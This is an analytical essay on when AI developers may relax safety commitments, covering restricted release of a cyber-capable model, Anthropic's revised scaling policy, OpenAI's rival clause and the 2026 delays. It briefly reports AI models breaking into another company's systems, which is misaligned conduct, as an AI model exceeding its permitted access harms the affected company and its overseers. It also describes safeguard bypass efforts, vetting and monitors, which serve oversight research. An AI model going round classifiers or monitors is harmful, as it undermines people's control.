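Software security staff could make a strong case for an exception in AI. A model that is very good at finding flaws would let them fix their products before criminals get a similar model. But its developer may not yet have safeguards that reliably stop criminals from using the model.

A classifier that blocks cyberattacks hinders defenders more than most safeguards do. Before repairing a flaw, an engineer often has to find it and prove that an attacker could exploit it, and until then her requests look much like a criminal's. A classifier strict enough to stop the criminal will often block her too. The developer could delay the release until it has a better classifier, release the model to everyone without a classifier, or give the model only to people it has checked.

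Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and other partners, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public and wanted better safeguards before offering similar models widely.

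Anthropic did not release the model to the public, so it did not have to drop the requirement for safeguards before general release. Vetting a small group of users took the place of the missing classifier. M-25-21 similarly allows government pilot projects to go ahead without the full set of precautions if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible.

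Some invented numbers show why limiting access can work so well. Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse the model for an attack. If ten million people get it, about 1,000 of them are attackers. If 50 organisations get it and each lets 100 employees use it, the expected number of attackers is 0.5, even if vetting screens none of them out. If those organisations also maintain the software that contains 70 per cent of the serious flaws, the limited release gives defenders 70 per cent of the benefit of the wide release, with 0.05 per cent as many attackers.

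Restricted access suits a model for defenders because a few organisations maintain much of the software that everyone uses. It would help less where the benefit depends on millions of people using the model, as with a medical assistant for patients.

OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks only five months after Anthropic's announcement, so the harm was also fairly near. Five months is too long to justify the kind of exception a pilot gets, but it is short for repairing thousands of flaws. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write and test a fix, and persuade users to install it, and for some open-source projects that person is a volunteer. Anthropic offered money and free use of the model, but a developer that gives defenders a head start should measure it by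 repairs completed rather than flaws found.

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic, a private company, decided who got protection first. The partners it named were mostly large American firms, and a small hospital's software supplier in Kenya had no obvious way to apply. Anthropic also gains when people believe its model is too powerful to release. Both objections are reasons for someone outside the company to review how it chooses partners, though neither shows that a public release would have been safer.

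Restricted access can fail. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, through one of the company's outside contractors. The users reportedly did not want to attack anyone. Other intruders might, and the model has no strict classifier to stop them. A developer that relies on vetting therefore has to watch the vetted accounts closely, limit how many people hold them and be able to cut one off within minutes.

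An emergency exception should suspend only the procedures that get in the way of the urgent work. Software makers who need help with cyberattacks do not need help with pathogens, so the developer can leave its biological classifier on for them. It can also keep its tests, its logs and the security around the model's weights, since these don't prevent anyone from finding flaws in software such as a browser.

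Anthropic made wider access depend on better safeguards rather than on a date. That makes sense when nobody can be sure when a safeguard will be ready, but it doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. A developer could say in advance what share of planted attacks a new classifier must stop and how many legitimate requests it may block. Otherwise the restriction may end because sales staff are impatient, or continue long after the safeguards are good enough.

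Developers also need to settle such exceptions in advance, because New York could soon fine them for departing from their own frameworks. A company that expects to give defenders early access should therefore include the exception in its framework and specify which office may grant it and what event ends it.

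## Competition as a reason to relax a safety commitment

A developer that wants to relax a safety rule because a rival is catching up usually cannot name the danger or the event that will end the exception, whereas a developer that gives defenders early access can. Competition between AI companies has gone on for years, all of them face it at once, and the executives who cite it profit if they get their exception. Legislators write emergency laws expecting the normal procedure to return, but nobody can say when the competition will end.

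Some developers argue that a strict safety rule makes the world less safe if only one company keeps it, so a weaker rule is better even when there is no emergency. This argument is easier to judge if we know why anyone would want a rule that is hard to drop.

### Rules that work because they are hard to suspend

An AI developer might promise, while competition is weak, never to release a model without certain protections, because it expects its executives to find persuasive reasons to break the rule once a rival is ahead. Ulysses does something similar in the *Odyssey* when he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He expects his own judgement to fail, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released.

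The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described a drawback of such rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy other diners. The ban keeps out a guide dog that would have annoyed nobody, but not a man who shouts into his phone. If the waiter may admit any dog that looks quiet, he is deciding for himself who is annoying instead of applying the ban. For Schauer, a rule has force of its own only if people follow it even when breaking it would serve its purpose better. Such a rule will therefore sometimes require the wrong act, and careful drafting can make these cases rarer but cannot eliminate them.

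People accept that drawback because they also make mistakes when they judge each case separately. Suppose the invented company has 100 models ready to release, each missing one required protection. It would be better to delay 80 of them and release the other 20.

- A strict rule to wait gives the wrong answer 20 times.
- Calm managers who judge nine cases in ten correctly are wrong 10 times.
- Managers under pressure, who approve all 20 of the sound releases and half of the 80 others, are wrong 40 times.

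Following the rule leads to worse decisions than calm judgement but better ones than judgement under pressure. The case for the rule is stronger if a wrong release could kill people and a needless wait would only cost money.

The result depends on how well whoever wrote the rule predicted the future. If releasing is right in 60 of the 100 cases, the rule is wrong 60 times, while the managers under pressure are wrong only 20 times. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about which of these situations AI developers are in.

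A rule that is hard to drop also lets other people plan. Because a company has promised to stop at a certain point, lawmakers may hold off on regulation and a worried researcher may take a job there. They lose that assurance if the company can cancel the promise whenever keeping it hurts its business.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relaxing a commitment has two premises and a conclusion:

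1. Rivals will go ahead whatever a careful developer does.
2. A careful developer that stops will lose its influence over how others build AI.
3. Stopping alone therefore does not lower the total risk, and may raise it.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

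Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and two rivals have a 2 per cent chance each, for a total of about 5 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to about 4 per cent. But if its research and example had been keeping each rival at 2 per cent rather than 2.5, the total stays at about 5 per cent. The argument holds only if the developer's influence removes at least as much risk as its own models add. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a company is likely to overestimate its good influence.

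There is evidence that rivals respond to each other, which weakens the argument that they will go ahead anyway. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the story but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they want to fit in. He adds that rivals may copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions.

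Every developer can also use the premise that its competitors will go on. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each predicts that the others will go on, so none of them stops, and the predictions come true only because all three companies acted on them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doubts that the real companies are like this. He believes that some of those close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, stopping them would take something stronger than a good example, such as a law. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. They think it has not yet done enough, though they recognise that the political climate is difficult.

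Developers also created part of the urgency themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that many of Anthropic's supporters had understood that it would not advance the frontier of AI abilities. By early 2026 its models were clearly at that frontier, which gave other developers a leader to chase. Criminal law in many places limits the defence of necessity for people who created the danger themselves, and a similar principle would make sense here. This principle doesn't settle what Anthropic should do now that the rivals exist, but it is a reason for outsiders to be sceptical the next time a leading company says it has no choice.

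A developer that pauses for several years would plausibly lose influence, because customers and researchers would leave and its safety research on old models might not apply to new ones. Karnofsky also argues that a company is more credible when it calls for a slowdown if it is winning, just as a chess player needs the better position to offer a draw. Mowshowitz replies that a developer can set an example from second place, and says Amodei admits this.

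The premise is much weaker for short delays. A company that releases its model six weeks late still has a frontier model, its staff and its access to government. So the premise may justify refusing to promise an indefinite pause, but it does not justify cutting two weeks from a test.

A company that stops alone does not lower the total risk, but its pause might change what governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action on the whole industry. They expect a much weaker reaction if a company publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

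Karnofsky expects the signal to fail, because a company may spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic was still in that position on biology after a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. A company that stopped on such inconclusive evidence might look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

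He is probably right about a pause based only on ambiguous test results. A pause would be harder to dismiss if models had broken into another company's systems, so the strength of this objection depends on what has gone wrong.

The conclusion also leaves out responsibility. In the invented example, the careful developer still imposes a 1 per cent risk on people who never agreed to it, even if the total risk would be the same without that developer. Most people do not excuse a drunk driver because other drivers on the road are drunk too. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged the moral case against imposing risks on people without their consent.

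### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, listed increasingly strict sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. If a model's abilities outgrew the protections Anthropic had ready, the company would pause training or delay the release.

According to Williams and Freund, even the first version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

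Since version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model's abilities outgrow its protections | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exception for rivals | No general promise to pause |
| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
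| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Required at a higher level of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of specific goals, none of them binding |
| Public account of the risk | Reports on particular models and their safeguards | A "Risk Report" on the overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

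Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

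People worry most about the situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to stop in that situation. If it goes ahead mainly because others are dangerous too, it must write a report describing the competition and what it has done to get regulation, and its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. These requirements are a check on hasty decisions, though both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

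Several revisions followed. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises do not cover. Under this version, at least 200 employees see a completely unredacted Risk Report, rather than all staff with regular clearance.

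Anthropic has redefined "highly capable" twice since February, a less noticeable change that may matter more. Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so Anthropic decides when the promises apply by controlling the definition. Under the July definition, a model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons probably connected to automated research. The second test is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, however much work the tools do. Anthropic explains that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

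### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and says he never saw a voluntary pause by one company as a main goal. He wanted policies that would make companies work harder on protections, give lawmakers tested examples to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks the old commitments did some of this but also caused three kinds of damage.

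*The commitments distorted risk assessment.* If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that protections were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it to be able to report a high risk without penalizing itself.

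One threshold concerned models that could do the work of a junior researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. This fits both Karnofsky's account of a company under pressure from its own rule and the critics' suspicion that a company will change a threshold when its models get close to it. The old threshold would not have required a pause by itself, but it did require Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

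*The commitments drew staff away from better work.* Karnofsky, who also doubts the emphasis on protecting model weights, writes that when Anthropic planned for the next level of protection, its policy seemed to require security against the best state-backed hackers within about two years. A report by RAND, an American research institute, calls the strictest version of such security "currently not possible". Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He compares this to a runner who trains for a world record when training for a personal best would have made her faster.

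If people think a requirement is unreasonable, they look for the easiest way to satisfy its wording. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy includes a mild example of a rule at odds with its purpose. The company had to complete its evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late, but it said the extra days had produced better tests. It then changed the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

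Karnofsky's standard is to get the most risk reduction for each unit of business cost. This is a sensible way to choose what to do first. Suppose one measure costs the invented company $5 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm, while another costs $100 million and prevents $200 million. The first prevents $12 of harm per dollar and the second only $2, so a safety team with limited support should begin with the first.

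But the second measure is also worthwhile because it prevents twice as much harm as it costs. A manager who looks only for the best ratio of harm prevented to cost might overlook it. The standard ranks safety measures but doesn't determine how much a company should be willing to pay for them in total, and competition mainly affects how much it is willing to pay. An expensive pause will nearly always have a poor ratio in the company's accounts, because outsiders get most of the benefit.

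His strongest evidence is that the old policy worked best where its goal was difficult but achievable, as with the weapons classifiers. This supports setting realistic goals, but it is weaker support for making them non-binding, because many people inside and outside the company thought the policy that included the classifier goal was binding.

He also has a stake in Anthropic keeping up with its rivals, because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His claims about pressure inside the company could still be right, but they are hard for anyone else to check.

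### The critics

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a web forum where much of the criticism appeared, agrees with part of Karnofsky's case. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out, and he thinks people should hold it to account for breaking a promise. He exempts Karnofsky, who had always described the policy to him as a weaker commitment.

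Thomas accepts much of this. He concedes that the early text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies that the company has made a U-turn. He told reporters that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

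Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old promise in practice. His main complaint is that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support or work for the company. He also thinks Karnofsky, who was frustrated that outsiders treated every loosening as dishonourable, misunderstands why the old policy worked. In Mowshowitz's view, the promise was useful because the expected anger discouraged Anthropic from breaking it. He doubts that missing a published goal will ever be embarrassing enough to have the same effect.

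If Anthropic asks people to judge each revision only on its merits, it is asking them to act like the waiter in Schauer's example, who judges each dog individually. Karnofsky objects that rigid commitments go wrong, but all rules sometimes do. He needs to show that these commitments went wrong so often that the company's judgement under pressure is the better guide. His evidence about unachievable security shows this for the highest levels, but not for every promise in the old policy.

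Other critics worried that if no developer promises to prove its models are safe before going ahead, proceeding without proof will become normal. Chris Painter of METR was also concerned that, without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually and go unnoticed, but he liked the emphasis on public reports about risk.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that any extra risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Their main worry about the new system is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

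They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. These are a better answer to the dispute than either the old policy or the new one. A company will probably find it impossible to keep a promise never to train a model until nobody can steal it. Promising outside testers 30 days with each major model might occasionally waste a month, but it is much less burdensome, so a company can make that rule very hard to suspend.

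### OpenAI's clause and the defence department's strategy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a model with a High or Critical ability in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

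The clause is narrower than the argument behind Anthropic's new policy, because it requires that a rival has already acted, and fear that one soon might is not enough. Public acknowledgement also makes quiet backsliding harder. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one sets a low floor. If OpenAI's classifier stops 95 per cent of attacks and a careless rival's stops 60 per cent, OpenAI could switch to one that stops 61 per cent and still be "more protective". It could argue that attackers can already use the rival's model, so the weaker classifier adds little harm. If every developer used the same clause, all their safeguards could end up only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

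The US defence department went further in its January 2026 AI strategy. It wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and it set up a board that could waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

OpenAI can relax a safeguard only after a specific act by a specific rival, while the defence department treats competition with other countries as a permanent reason for haste. Some of the requirements the department can now waive are probably clutter, and a board that removed only those would make the department faster and no less safe. But a board whose purpose is to remove obstacles has little reason to ask what each requirement was for.

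The strategy leaves statutes in place because a department cannot waive an act of Congress. The clearest difference between a law and a company's policy is that a developer under pressure can rewrite only the policy. A law also binds the developer's domestic competitors, which removes much of the competitive argument for relaxing a safety commitment, though not the part about competitors in other countries.

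### What the delays of autumn 2026 show

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. By the end of November, two had accepted delays. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic had postponed pre-training and introduced its 14-day wait. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* carries a CNN report that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new advanced models, although it had recently updated existing ones. Amodei announced the delays eleven days after Anthropic went public, and the report quotes him as calling them "costly".

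These delays weaken the second premise, at least for short periods. A company can lose six weeks during a race and still be among the leaders. The delays also support Karnofsky's preference for flexibility. Nobody writing a policy in 2023 would have known to require monitors that could stop a training run within seconds, but the companies could design their delays around what had just gone wrong.

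These delays are much weaker evidence that binding promises are unnecessary. OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company, when regulators and the public were watching. Both companies also slowed down in the same few months, so neither had to wait while the other moved ahead. A harder test would be a delay by one company, with no recent scandal, while its main rival took the lead. Because the delays were voluntary, each company could end its own when it chose, and nobody outside was entitled to object.

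Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a serious cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count as extended, but it is longer than he seemed to expect.

The new non-binding goals have had some success too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to find ways round its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its *bug bounty*, which pays people for such discoveries. It had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 1, 2027, but it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. However, the company judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to delay a product. A non-binding goal that conflicts with a launch date would be a better test.

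### Whether companies keep to their frameworks

A promise binds a company only if somebody can tell when the company breaks it, and there is little independent evidence on whether companies keep their safety promises. The most detailed account of lapses is Anthropic's own 2024 review. Besides the evaluations that were three days late, the review found that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a company that reviews itself decides what to look for and how serious its lapses are.

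Outside researchers have mostly had to work from public documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The average score was a little over half overall but 17 per cent on the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get a low score, so these figures measure openness as much as conduct.

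*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from older safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and one that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. The companies generally did not state how much risk they would tolerate, or how capable a model would have to be before they paused development. The review covers what companies promised, not what they did, but it matters for compliance because no one can show that a company has broken a promise that is too vague to test.

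Anthropic has committed to a third-party review about once a year of whether it follows its main procedures. The reviewers check whether the company did what it said, not whether this made anyone safer. They might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it, even if the report was wrong. Under the new policy, they could most usefully check how often Anthropic went ahead after judging a risk to be high, and whether it gave competition as the reason.
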